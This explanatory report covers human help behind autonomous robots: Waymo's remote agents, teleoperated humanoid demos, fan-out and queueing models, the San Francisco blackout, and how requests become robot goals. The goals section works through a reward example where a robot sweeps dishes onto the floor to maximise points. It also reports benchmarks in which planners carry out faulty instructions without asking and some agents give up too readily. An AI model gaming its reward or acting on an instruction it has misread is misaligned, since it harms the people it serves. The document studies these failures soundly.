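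The office also presents remote assistance as largely unknown to the public before the inquiry. The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention* objects that Waymo had described its remote help openly since May 2024 and that much of the press alarm was overdone. This is a fair defence against the charge that Waymo hid its agents, but the company still does not disclose how often they help.

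### Humanoids with a person inside the headset

Car companies mostly use people for advice, while makers of humanoid robots more often have people control the robot's movements. 1X, a robotics company in Palo Alto, sells a home robot called NEO for about $20,000. According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the robot works autonomously by default, and the owner can schedule a session with a company "Expert" who guides it through a chore it doesn't know. 1X also describes this as remote supervision, which sounds much like what a Waymo agent does. But Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes operators who teleoperate the robot using virtual-reality headsets. Owners can also pilot NEO themselves with a phone app and a headset.

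When the *Wall Street Journal* tried 1X's robot NEO in October 2025, the reporter heard a voice say, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building," according to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). The YouTube technology reviewer Marques Brownlee watched the *Journal*'s film and concluded that a person had controlled the robot throughout. He added that 1X had labelled two scenes in which NEO acted by itself, opening a door and putting away dishes. Bernt Børnich of 1X replied that every action marked as AI was fully autonomous and that he hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026.

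A year later the robot was on sale, but an operator in a headset still controlled it, according to the Russian magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with "autonomous by default". Both descriptions could be accurate if NEO does simple jobs alone and operators do most of the others, but 1X's product page doesn't give the share of chores or hours that either handles.

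Demonstrations are even harder to interpret, because on film a robot that is programmed in advance or controlled live can look the same as one that decides for itself. In July 2026, 1X showed NEO's new hands screwing in a light bulb, building with Lego and picking grapes. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) relays a report in *WIRED* that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them live. A programmed hand repeats preset movements and may fail if the grapes are in another place, while a teleoperated hand has a person watching the grapes.

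WBUR's *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics unveil humanoid robot Atlas at CES* (2026) reports that an engineer piloted Atlas from nearby when Boston Dynamics first showed the humanoid in public, in January 2026. The company's manager for humanoids said that Atlas would move around on its own in real work. The demonstration was good evidence of the robot's balance and joints, but almost no evidence of its ability to choose what to do. A person also steered NEO from the side at a robotics summit in 2026, according to Humanoid.guide's *Robotics Summit Report Flags Humanoid Teleoperation Limits*. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, said at the summit that most humanoids people see are either under remote control or restricted to very specific paths and chores.

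Viewers often cannot tell whether a robot in a video is acting autonomously or a person is steering it. Token Runner checked ten videos from six humanoid makers in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was autonomous, and one had labels for some parts. Five gave no indication, and the reviewers could not check the tenth. None of the videos indicated when a person was steering. DigiconAsia's *Academic report reveals hidden human labor in humanoid-robot demos* (2026) covers an academic report with a broader complaint, that companies market humanoids as autonomous while relying on remote operators and on low-paid workers who produce training data.

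Figure makes the boldest claims of independence. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid that unloads and reloads a dishwasher across a full-sized kitchen in four minutes, with no resets and no human intervention. In May 2026 the company streamed a fleet of its robots sorting parcels for 81 hours. They handled more than 100,000 parcels without teleoperation, according to Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026), though one leading roboticist called the event more of a "science project" than commercial proof. A public stream is better evidence than an edited film because failures are harder to cut out. Viewers can see whether anybody walks up to a robot, but they have to trust the company that nobody is operating the robots remotely.

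Markey's inquiry covered only road vehicles, so it produced no figures for pavement delivery robots or drones. Anyone assessing one of those services would have to ask its operator, as Markey did, whether staff steer the machine, approve its plans, or retrieve it when it gets stuck. Even a service that needs staff only to retrieve stuck machines may need them often.

### Why the counts are hard to compare

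Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis covers 10,000 miles in a week and sends 400 requests to remote staff. The cars resolve 300 before anyone answers. Staff answer the other 100, confirming the car's plan in 60 cases and changing it in 40. Nobody drives a car remotely, but employees go out to recover two. The numbers are invented, but all the categories appear in the companies' letters.

| What counts as an intervention | Miles per intervention |
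|---|---|
| Any request from a car | 25 |
| Any answer from a person | 100 |
| An answer that changes the plan | 250 |
| A recovery on the street | 5,000 |
| Remote driving | None in 10,000 miles |

A company could honestly publish any of these rows, and the second-to-last looks 200 times better than the first. Disengagements, the most familiar statistic for self-driving cars, can also mislead. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving, typically made by a safety driver in a test car. Remote advice doesn't count as one because the automated system keeps driving, so a taxi could request advice every mile and still have no disengagements.

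Companies can also lower their counts of help requests without making their robots more capable. Waymo's cars send some requests as a precaution, even when they could confidently proceed. If engineers raised the level of uncertainty at which a car requests help, the number of requests would fall, but safety might too. Avoiding difficult streets or bad weather would also reduce requests. Waymo told Markey that improvements to its system have materially reduced requests per mile. That is quite likely, but without the figures and some record of how the threshold and routes changed, nobody outside the company can check how much of the reduction came from better driving.

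Percentages can also mislead. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 percent now. Suppose there were once 100 requests in a given distance, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other ten requests stayed constant, the new share implies that the total has fallen to about 11. If the other requests rose to 94, the total would still be 100. Motional attributes the change to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance, and it may well be right, but the percentage shows only that the mix of problems has changed.

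For humanoids, companies prefer to report time without intervention. Figure's 81 hours were clock time during which a fleet shared the work, so they do not show how long any one robot can run before it needs help. A total of 80 hours could also mean ten robots working eight hours each. The task matters even more than how the hours are counted, because a robot sorting parcels at one station sees much the same scene thousands of times, while a home robot may face a new kitchen on every job.

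A robot's success rate also depends on how the test treats interventions. Token Runner reports that in September 2026 Figure tested a newer model in 30 homes that the robots had never seen. Training the model first on video of people raised its success rate from 9 to 56 percent. Figure stopped a trial and recorded a failure whenever a person had to step in for safety. A company using a looser rule, which let the robot continue after a person helped, would report a higher rate for the same machine.

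May Mobility refused to give Markey its rate of remote sessions, partly because companies measure such things differently, so the figures "aren't comparable and could be misleading". It is right, and the figures will stay that way as long as the seven companies keep their definitions and numbers private. A regulator could make them comparable by requiring every company to report each category in the table above separately, per mile driven.

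## How many robots can one person supervise?

A person who helps several robots can usually attend to only one at a time. The others work alone in the meantime, and any that get stuck must wait. Engineers use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can keep working at once. It depends mainly on how long each robot can work without attention and how much attention it then needs.

### The fan-out formula

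A robot usually works well just after a person gives it instructions, but its performance tends to fall as it drifts off course, meets an obstacle or runs out of things to do. Neglect time is how long a person can leave the robot alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person must then spend on it before leaving it again.

Suppose a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. It uses one minute in every ten of its supervisor's time, so she can look after ten such robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive this in two steps. They first calculate a robot's attention demand, which is the fraction of a person's time that it uses:

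attention demand = interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

In the example this is 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or one tenth. Fan-out is 1 divided by the attention demand:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues explain the same result another way in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005). While one robot works alone for nine minutes, the supervisor has time for one-minute interactions with nine others, so she can supervise ten in total. If the robots differ, each one's neglect time must be long enough for her to serve all the others. She could not supervise this team of ten if one robot could work alone for only three minutes, because serving the other nine takes nine minutes.

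Engineers can raise fan-out by lengthening the neglect time or shortening the interaction time. Either doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes or halving the interaction time to 30 seconds gives a fan-out of 19. But a longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. As Olsen and Goodrich point out, a robot that drives more slowly takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its supervisor can ignore it for longer, but it also gets less done. A robot that took its orders in formal logic might work alone for hours, but writing the orders could use up all the time saved.

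Fan-out also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. If a company tolerates robots standing idle for a few minutes, each person can supervise more robots. A claim that one person can run ten robots therefore means little without the task, the setting and the performance standard.

### What the formula leaves out

Interaction time tends to grow with the number of robots, although the formula treats it as fixed. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts in *Fan-out*: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next, and giving the command. A supervisor with one robot can skip the choosing and most of the recalling. If these two steps raised interaction time from one minute to two in a larger team, fan-out would fall from 10 to 5.5. Crandall and colleagues add that a robot's performance may keep falling while its supervisor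 catches up on its situation, so she has to return before performance reaches the minimum.

The formula also assumes that robots need help in turn. If two get stuck at the same moment, one has to wait. Mary Cummings and colleagues added this waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With nine minutes alone, one minute of help and an average wait of 30 seconds, the answer is seven robots instead of ten.

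The order in which a person serves the robots also matters. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that simulated robots surveying an area covered ground much faster under a better scheduling rule than under first come, first served. It also found that the largest team a person could manage was always at least as large as the fan-out estimate. This conflicts with the usual complaint that the formula is too optimistic, but the result comes from mathematics and simulation, and people may choose which robot to serve next less well than a scheduling rule does.

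### What happened when people tried it

Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots that searched a maze for ten targets. Their first volunteers often took the payment without trying hard, so they organised races with cash prizes. Groups of eight people competed, and each person had 18 robots available. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, others bounced off and kept going, and the most capable planned a path around nearby obstacles. All three types had the same controls. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots active at once.

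| Robot | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a path | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Olsen and Wood couldn't time the thinking behind each interaction, so they estimated the effort by dividing the average time a robot stayed active by the fan-out. Since the controls were identical, this effort should have been about the same for every robot, and in these two tests it was. On a smaller screen that people had to scroll, the effort rose and the path-planning robots' fan-out fell from 5.11 to 3.97. The formula fitted less well when people were very busy with one robot. The fastest of the simple robots had a fan-out of 0.89, so people couldn't keep even one moving all the time.

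In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings had twelve people supervise teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots. Each team had eight minutes to carry objects out of a maze, which then "blew up" with any robots still inside. To pick up an object, the person had to find a city on a map, a stand-in for identifying something on video. People collected more objects with more robots, up to six. But they left more robots behind with six or eight than with two or four, so the best team size was between four and six. People also became worse at choosing which robot to help as the team grew.

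Crandall and Cummings then tried four published ways of predicting that best team size, and none was consistently right. The basic formula's answer changed with the size of the team they measured. Neglect times looked short when people had two robots, because they often changed the robots' routes, whereas people with eight left them alone for longer. Adding waiting time to the formula made its predictions steadier but too low. The experiment used twelve people and a simulated maze, so it can't show how many robots a real operator could handle. It did show that the formula is flawed, because the measured neglect time depends on the supervisor's habits as well as the robot's ability.

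*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) corrects this flaw by splitting neglect time into how long the robot can work by itself and how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the less accurate the person's estimate is, the further fan-out falls below that limit.

If a supervisor expects a robot that can work alone for nine minutes to last only four, she returns after four and has time for five robots instead of ten. If she expects it to last fourteen, she returns five minutes late. Each of her ten robots then works for nine minutes in every fifteen, so on average six are working, compared with nine if she had judged correctly. In this example, training the supervisor better could help as much as improving the robot.

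In the experiment by Perkins and colleagues, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, and the new one was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a second test domain with more uncertainty. Both results, though, come from the same research group's own simulations. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes one of the group's test beds, a simulated escape room where players send robots to fetch keys and estimate how long each will work alone. Remote operators of real vehicles don't normally make such an estimate, because the vehicle contacts them when it needs help.

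One person can supervise more robots by commanding them in groups instead of one by one. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that this was necessary for large teams but made it harder to observe and direct any single robot. Software can also help by choosing which robot needs attention most. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, trained software on the choices people make when they have few enough robots to watch them all. Twelve people then each managed twelve simulated robots, and did significantly better when the software chose for them. Robots that learn from corrections may also need fewer of them later.

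### Seventy agents and 3,000 vehicles

According to Waymo's staffing figures for February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Whether this is enough depends on how often the vehicles request help and how long an answer takes. If an answer took 30 seconds (an assumption, not a Waymo figure), an agent would need about 21 minutes to answer one request from each of 43 vehicles. All 70 agents would then be busy all the time if every vehicle asked for help about every 21 minutes.

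Not all 3,000 vehicles are on the road at once. If 2,000 were driving, each agent would cover about 29, and requests at the same rate would take up only two-thirds of the agent's time.

A company needs this slack because requests don't arrive at regular intervals. Under the same assumption, 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute. If 126 arrive in an average minute, the agents are busy 90 percent of the time and can clear a backlog at 14 requests a minute. At 99 percent they have almost no spare time, so a backlog from one busy minute lasts much longer and another busy minute may add to it. The waits below come from a standard queueing model in which requests arrive at random, answers vary in length and any free agent takes the next request.

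| Share of agents' time in use | Average wait for an agent | Time to clear 70 extra requests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 1 second | 5 minutes |
| 95% | About 5 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 99% | About 39 seconds | 50 minutes |

Above 100 percent, the backlog grows until requests fall or vehicles leave the road.

The waits at 90 percent are so short largely because the agents share the work. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* distinguishes a "call center", where operators serve whichever robot needs them, from giving each operator her own robots. If each agent answered only her own vehicles, the average wait at 90 percent in the same model would be about four and a half minutes, because a vehicle would wait for its own agent even when others were free. Simulations in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, also gave evidence that operators may be more effective below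 their maximum capacity.

The queueing model assumes that vehicles' requests are independent of one another. This is reasonable when the cause is a double-parked van, but not when it is an event that affects a whole city.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how many of its cars had stopped and why, and Waymo (2026) described in a filing what the cars did.

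Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to proceed, and waits for an answer. Agents usually answer promptly. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty. At about 3 pm Waymo began to recall some of them because its own facilities had also lost power.

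At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal. Agents took longer to respond, and some cars waited at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. According to Fortune, some stopped in the middle of an intersection and other drivers had to swerve around them. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park the cars or call them back to its depots. It resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

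Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per vehicle. During each stop, the car met the commission's definition of one that cannot proceed without outside help. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96 percent of these stops, and staff or others retrieved it by hand in the rest. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved.

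The count of 1,593 stops is a poor measure of how much trouble the backlog of requests caused. Not all the stops were at dark signals, and Waymo says some may have come from heavy traffic, other drivers' erratic behaviour or ordinary waits behind a stationary vehicle. It also says that, without reviewing each stop, nobody can always tell whether the car needed the help it got. But the count also leaves out waits of less than two minutes, and even a one-minute wait can hold up a busy junction.

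The cars handled most of the dark signals, crossing more than 7,000 that day according to a Waymo statement quoted by Stanford CIS. Many of the cars that waited could probably have crossed too, but their software required a person to confirm first. That precaution is sensible when one signal fails and an agent is free, but it can leave a car standing in the road when signals fail across a third of a city. If all 829 vehicles had requested confirmation at once, 70 agents taking 30 seconds per answer would have needed about six minutes to reach the last one, and by then the first cars might have been requesting confirmation at their next junction.

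Waymo's remedies aim mainly to prevent such a surge:

- An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner.
- Staff can mark a region as having a blackout. This gives the cars more context, and they send fewer requests.
- A software update for the whole fleet lets cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive, and Waymo also promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders.

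If cars send fewer requests, the same agents can support more of them, but safety may suffer if agents had been preventing mistakes at dark junctions. The filing does not show how often they did. Waymo, which had an obvious interest in saying so, told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the proceeding needed to address.

Cars could also reduce the need for help by cooperating. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that clearing them may be difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) analysed remote supervisors taking control of automated vehicles during dangerous merges onto a highway. When the vehicles on the highway shared their plans and made room for the merging one, fewer supervisors were needed per vehicle as automated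 vehicles became more common. This mathematical result covers one manoeuvre and assumes that the vehicles can communicate, but it shows that a larger fleet need not require proportionally more people.

More agents would not solve every problem. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there again in November 2026 after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Faster answers from agents would have done little for a car facing deep water. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the company stopped all service in the city the following week, before more storms arrived. That pause left the cars with no practical autonomy in the city, even on streets that stayed dry.

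### Hospital robots and busy staff

Hospital delivery robots need people in the same building to load them, take the deliveries at the other end and, after some trips, clean them. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, November 2026) used a computer simulation to study when robots should request this help. The simulation replayed 33,079 real transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg, but it simulated the robots, the staff and the urgency of each request. Two robots worked alongside 8 to 30 porters, depending on the shift.

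For each request, a dispatch program decided whether to send a porter or a robot. One version forecast how each choice would occupy the staff and picked whichever would make deliveries least late overall, giving more weight to urgent deliveries. It tended to send robots when many requests were waiting, which was when the porters were busiest. Where porters did some or all of the robot support, 46 percent of robot trips began when no porter was free, compared with 18 percent when the program sent about the same number of robots at random.

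The researchers then added the condition that a robot could go only if suitable workers were free to load it and to receive the delivery. The table gives daily averages across 18 combinations of staffing and information.

| Per day, for two robots | Forecast alone | Forecast and free staff |
|---|---|---|
| Robot trips | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Calls to staff | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| Time robots waited for people | 36.1 minutes | 15.5 minutes |
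| Staff time released | 11.9 minutes | 6.5 minutes |

Staff time released is the carrying time that robots saved, minus the time people spent helping them. The condition spared busy staff and made deliveries less late, but it nearly halved the time saved. Most of the improvement came from using the robots less, since each trip still required about two and a half calls and the average wait per call fell only from 6.3 to 6.2 minutes. Even with the condition, deliveries were slightly later on average than when porters carried everything.

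The released time also overstates what the staff gained. When porters did all the robot support, the forecast alone released 4.7 minutes a day, but the porters missed as much of their other work as they did without robots, because the calls came at bad moments. With the added condition, they missed 7.4 fewer minutes of other work per day than without robots.

The exact figures could be quite different in a real hospital, because in the simulation each worker became unavailable on a fixed 30-minute cycle and nobody ever ignored a robot. Siwek and Świetlicka also devised the condition after seeing where the first program went wrong, and they have not tried it on a ward. Still, the two robots often had to wait even though staff far outnumbered them, so a high ratio of staff to robots does not guarantee prompt help.

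The simulation also tested letting the robot leave its load in a receptacle, which reduced the help each trip needed because nobody had to be there to receive it. With this change, the forecasting program freed 24.0 minutes of staff time a day instead of 18.2 in comparable conditions. The change also halved the gap in lateness between using robots and using porters alone. The model did not include the work of emptying the receptacle later.

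## What is lost when a person's goal becomes a robot's instructions?

A person who gives a robot a task usually wants more than she says. Suppose a woman tells her household robot to "clear the table" after dinner. The table has nine plates and dishes on it, and a half-full glass of wine. She wants the dishes in the kitchen, unbroken, and she wants to finish the wine. The robot's software has to turn her words into a goal, the goal into a plan and the plan into movements of an arm, and each step can lose part of what she wanted.

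| Step | In this example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Dishes in the kitchen, wine within reach | She hasn't thought about the glass |
| Words | "Clear the table" | The sentence doesn't mention the glass |
| Formal goal or reward | "No object is on the table" | Dishes on the floor satisfy the goal |
| Plan | Stack everything and carry it out | The glass goes on top of the stack |
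| Movement | Grip, lift, carry | The gripper tilts the glass and spills the wine |

A robot with a perfect arm may still take a person's wine away because its software misinterpreted her request. It may also interpret the request correctly and then spill the wine. Someone who sees only the stain on the carpet can't tell which step failed.

### Goals at design time and goals in use

In *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, Leahy and Siu (2024) point out that people convey goals to a robot at two times. During design, future users and experts explain what the robot should do, and the engineers build their understanding of this into the machine. Once it is in use, its owner makes particular requests through whatever interface the engineers have provided. If the engineers of the table-clearing robot decided that "clear" means carrying everything to the kitchen, that decision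 applies at every dinner, even when somebody is still drinking.

Leahy and Siu blame much of the difficulty on an expectation gap. People take for granted a lot of knowledge that someone has to give a robot. A person fetching something from a room with a sleeping baby will be quiet without being told. Someone going for milk will try the fridge, or look for a kitchen if no fridge is in sight. Language models now supply much of this general knowledge, but they can't supply facts about a particular evening, such as whether the woman has finished her wine.

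The gap can also arise during design. Experts do much of their work automatically and tend to leave those parts out when they describe it, so Leahy and Siu recommend that engineers watch experts work as well as interview them. Leahy and Siu also list fifteen expectations that people commonly have of one another, for example that someone looks at an object they are about to handle. Designers would compare each expectation with each part of the robot, such as its motion planner, and where the two differ, either change the design or warn users. This seems sensible, but Leahy and Siu argue for it from theory and report no trial on a real project.

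### Formal goals and rewards

A traditional planning program needs a goal that it can check. In the Planning Domain Definition Language, a common notation for such programs, an engineer describes the starting state, the actions available to the robot and the state it should reach. If that state is "no object is on the table", the shortest plan may be to push everything onto the floor. Changing the goal to "every object is in the kitchen" would protect the dishes, but the robot would also take away a glass that someone is still using.

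A reward, which is a number the robot's software is designed to maximize, can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each of ten objects it removes from the table and loses 0.01 points per second. Carrying one object to the kitchen takes 20 seconds, while sweeping all ten onto the floor takes 5 seconds and breaks every one. The last column shows the effect of adding a 1-point penalty for each broken object.

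| Behaviour | Original reward | With a penalty for breakages |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep everything onto the floor | 9.95 | −0.05 |
| Carry everything to the kitchen | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Carry the dishes and leave the glass | 7.20 | 7.20 |

The penalty stops the robot from breaking the dishes, but the robot still scores more by taking the wine than by leaving it. The engineer could add another penalty for removing unfinished drinks, but someone has to think of each such case first, and there may be a new one at the next dinner, such as a half-finished jigsaw on the table.

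Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) note in *CoFineLLM* that writing correct formal specifications takes considerable expertise and effort, which is why many researchers now let people instruct robots in ordinary language. Others keep the formal goal but have software write it. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), for instance, deals with translating sentences into temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time such as "keep the glass upright until it reaches the sink".

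### From a sentence to a movement

A language-model planner receives the request, a description of the scene and usually a list of the robot's skills, and writes out steps such as "pick up the glass". Separate software then turns each step into movement. The language model may suggest steps that the robot can't perform. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that SayCan, an early planner of this kind, accounts for this by combining the model's score for a step with a learned estimate of whether the robot can do it in its present surroundings.

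Suppose the language model gives "put the glass in the dishwasher" a score of 0.6 and "carry the glass to the sink" a score of 0.4. The robot succeeds with the dishwasher 30 percent of the time and with the sink 90 percent. Multiplying each score by its success rate gives 0.18 for the dishwasher and 0.36 for the sink, so the robot heads for the sink. The calculation keeps the robot from trying a task it would probably fail, but neither the score nor the success rate measures whether the woman wants her glass moved.

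A vision-language-action model is a single system that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, so there may be no written plan for anyone to check beforehand. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) warns that when such a model misunderstands an instruction, the mistake carries through to perception, planning and control.

The model may also have learned to ignore the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) compared an ordinary vision-language-action model with one that never received instructions, using four groups of simulated tasks. In three groups, each scene was paired with only one task, and the model without instructions succeeded in 86.0 to 99.6 percent of attempts, about as often as the ordinary one. In the fourth group, where the same scene could be paired with several tasks, it succeeded in only 9.8 percent of attempts, compared with 97.4 percent for the ordinary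 model. Good results on the first three groups are therefore weak evidence that a model follows instructions. A robot that had only seen people clear tables completely might well make the same movements for "clear the table but leave the glass" as for "clear the table".

### Tests with faulty requests

Whether a request is clear can depend on the scene as well as the wording. *SG-CoT* (2026) gives the example of "pick up the cup", which is ambiguous if there are several cups or none.

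*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as robot planners on 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Each instruction came with a photograph of a real scene. Some named an object that wasn't there or could refer to several objects. Others depended on the user's taste, contradicted themselves or were impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. A model passed if it asked for clarification or otherwise declined to act.

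Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest pass rate, at 39.0 percent of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google made specifically for robots, passed 16.5 percent, and the weakest model passed 9.2 percent. Across all six models, the pass rate was 41.3 percent when the object was missing but only 2.6 percent when several objects fitted the description. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 most often failed by picking one of the possible objects without asking. More reasoning effort made the results worse. Yeke and colleagues suggest that it may help a model build a plausible workaround instead of recognising that it should stop.

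Yeke and colleagues tested better prompts on a sample of 1,000 instructions, telling two models that they could decline and giving them examples. The pass rate rose from 18.2 to 93.6 percent for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4 to 88.6 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini. But every instruction in the test called for declining, so a robot that refused everything would have scored 100 percent. The test therefore can't show whether the models would also have refused reasonable requests with the new prompts. Some of the marking is also debatable. A model failed if it planned to search for a missing object, although a person who asks for an object may want the robot to look for it.

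Robots risk refusing instructions too readily. *VLN-NF* (2026) studied agents told to navigate to an object that isn't there. These agents may settle on something similar or search indefinitely, but simply giving them a "not found" option can make them give up too early.

The planners in Yeke's test only wrote plans, whereas *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight vision-language-action models that moved a simulated robot arm. It altered the instructions for standard tasks so that they no longer made sense, for instance by naming an object that wasn't in the scene, and compared each run with one in which the same model had a sound instruction. With sound instructions, the models completed 78.7 to 99.0 percent of the tasks. With faulty ones, they still completed the original task, which the instruction no longer asked for, in 22.5 to 77.2 percent of runs. The average was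 64.3 percent when the instruction named an object that wasn't there.

A robot that failed a task had not necessarily refused it. Hou and colleagues looked at cases where a model had completed the sound version of a task but failed the faulty one. In the failed runs, the gripper still moved an average of 59 to 74 percent as far towards the original object as it had in the successful run, depending on the model. They call this "failed persistence". Similarly, a robot that leaves the wine on the table may have tried to take the glass and missed.

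Telling these models to check the request before acting gave mixed results. With one model, π0-FAST, it cut completion of faulty tasks by 20.8 percentage points but also cut completion of sound tasks by 38.8 points. A similar prompt worked much better on Yeke's planners, perhaps because they produce text and can write a question, while the arm-controlling models could decline only through their movements.

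### Deciding when to ask

A robot could avoid many of these mistakes by asking about everything, but each question is an intervention that takes up somebody's time. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, proposed a method called KnowNo for deciding when to ask. It relies on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. For a single decision, it works as follows:

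1. The researchers collect example scenes and requests (400 in their tests), mark the correct next step in each, and record the score that the language model gave to that step.
2. They choose a target success rate, such as 85 percent, and set the threshold at the score that the correct step reached in about 85 percent of the examples.
3. In a new scene, the language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then scores all five.
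4. The robot keeps the options that score at least as high as the threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the robot has three options for the glass: take it to the kitchen (0.55), leave it on the table (0.35) or pour the wine back into the bottle (0.10). Taking it and leaving it both pass, so the robot asks the woman which she wants. A robot that always followed the highest score would have taken the glass. This one would too if the threshold were 0.4, because only one option would pass. Raising the target success rate lowers the threshold, which usually leads to more questions.

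The method works even though a score of 0.55 doesn't mean that the step has a 55 percent chance of being right, because it sets the threshold using examples that show how highly the model tends to score correct steps. If the scores are unreliable, the threshold is lower and the robot asks more often.

The guarantee is that the robot, with the help it requests, will complete at least 85 percent of new tasks. Ren and colleagues set the threshold cautiously, so that there is only a 1 percent chance of drawing a set of examples for which this fails. The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

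- New scenes and requests come from the same mix as the examples.
- The person gives the correct answer when the robot asks.
- The text that the language model receives describes the objects correctly.
- The robot can carry out the step it selects.

Even then, the guarantee is an average over all tasks. If one dinner in twenty has an unfinished drink, the robot could take the drink away every time and still meet a target of 85 percent.

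Ren and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the language model had been given. With a target success rate of 75 percent, the arm completed 74 percent of 50 trials, compared with 38 percent when it never asked for help. But it asked for help in 92 percent of trials, so it completed at most 8 percent on its own. The task was deliberately ambiguous, and clearer requests should need fewer questions. The method also assumes that the robot can carry out its steps, but a mobile robot tested in an office kitchen had a correct plan in 87 percent of cases and completed the task in only 76 percent.

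Later researchers have tried to reduce the number of questions robots ask. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model so that fewer wrong options would pass the threshold alongside the right one. In a simulated grid world with a target of 95 percent, this cut the share of steps that needed help from 12.7 percent under ordinary training to 9.7 percent. Their results for different targets show the downside of a stronger guarantee.

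| Target | Steps that needed help | Missions planned without help | Missions planned correctly, with any help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.0% | 92.2% | 97.0% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 70.3% | 97.6% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 49.8% | 98.7% |
| 96% | 13.3% | 38.3% | 99.0% |

Even with the lowest target, 97 percent of the plans were correct. Raising the target to 96 percent added two correct plans per hundred but cut the share of missions the robot planned without help from 92 to 38 percent. That might be worth it for a robot that handles medicines, but hardly for one that clears tables.

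Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped the assumption that the robot can carry out whatever it selects. Their software generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model scores these descriptions along with the option "none of the above", and a calibrated threshold determines which options remain. If one outcome remains, the robot acts. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements by hand.

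One test used a real arm, a cup, and two bins labelled "clean" and "dirty". If a person says "move the cup to a bin", the robot can ask which one. If the person says "the dirty bin" but all ten movements would end at the clean one, more questions won't help, and a person has to guide the arm. Human input took up 6 percent of the robot's steps, counting each question as one step, compared with 10 percent when a person watched throughout and intervened whenever they saw fit. The guarantee holds only if the descriptions match what the movements would really do.

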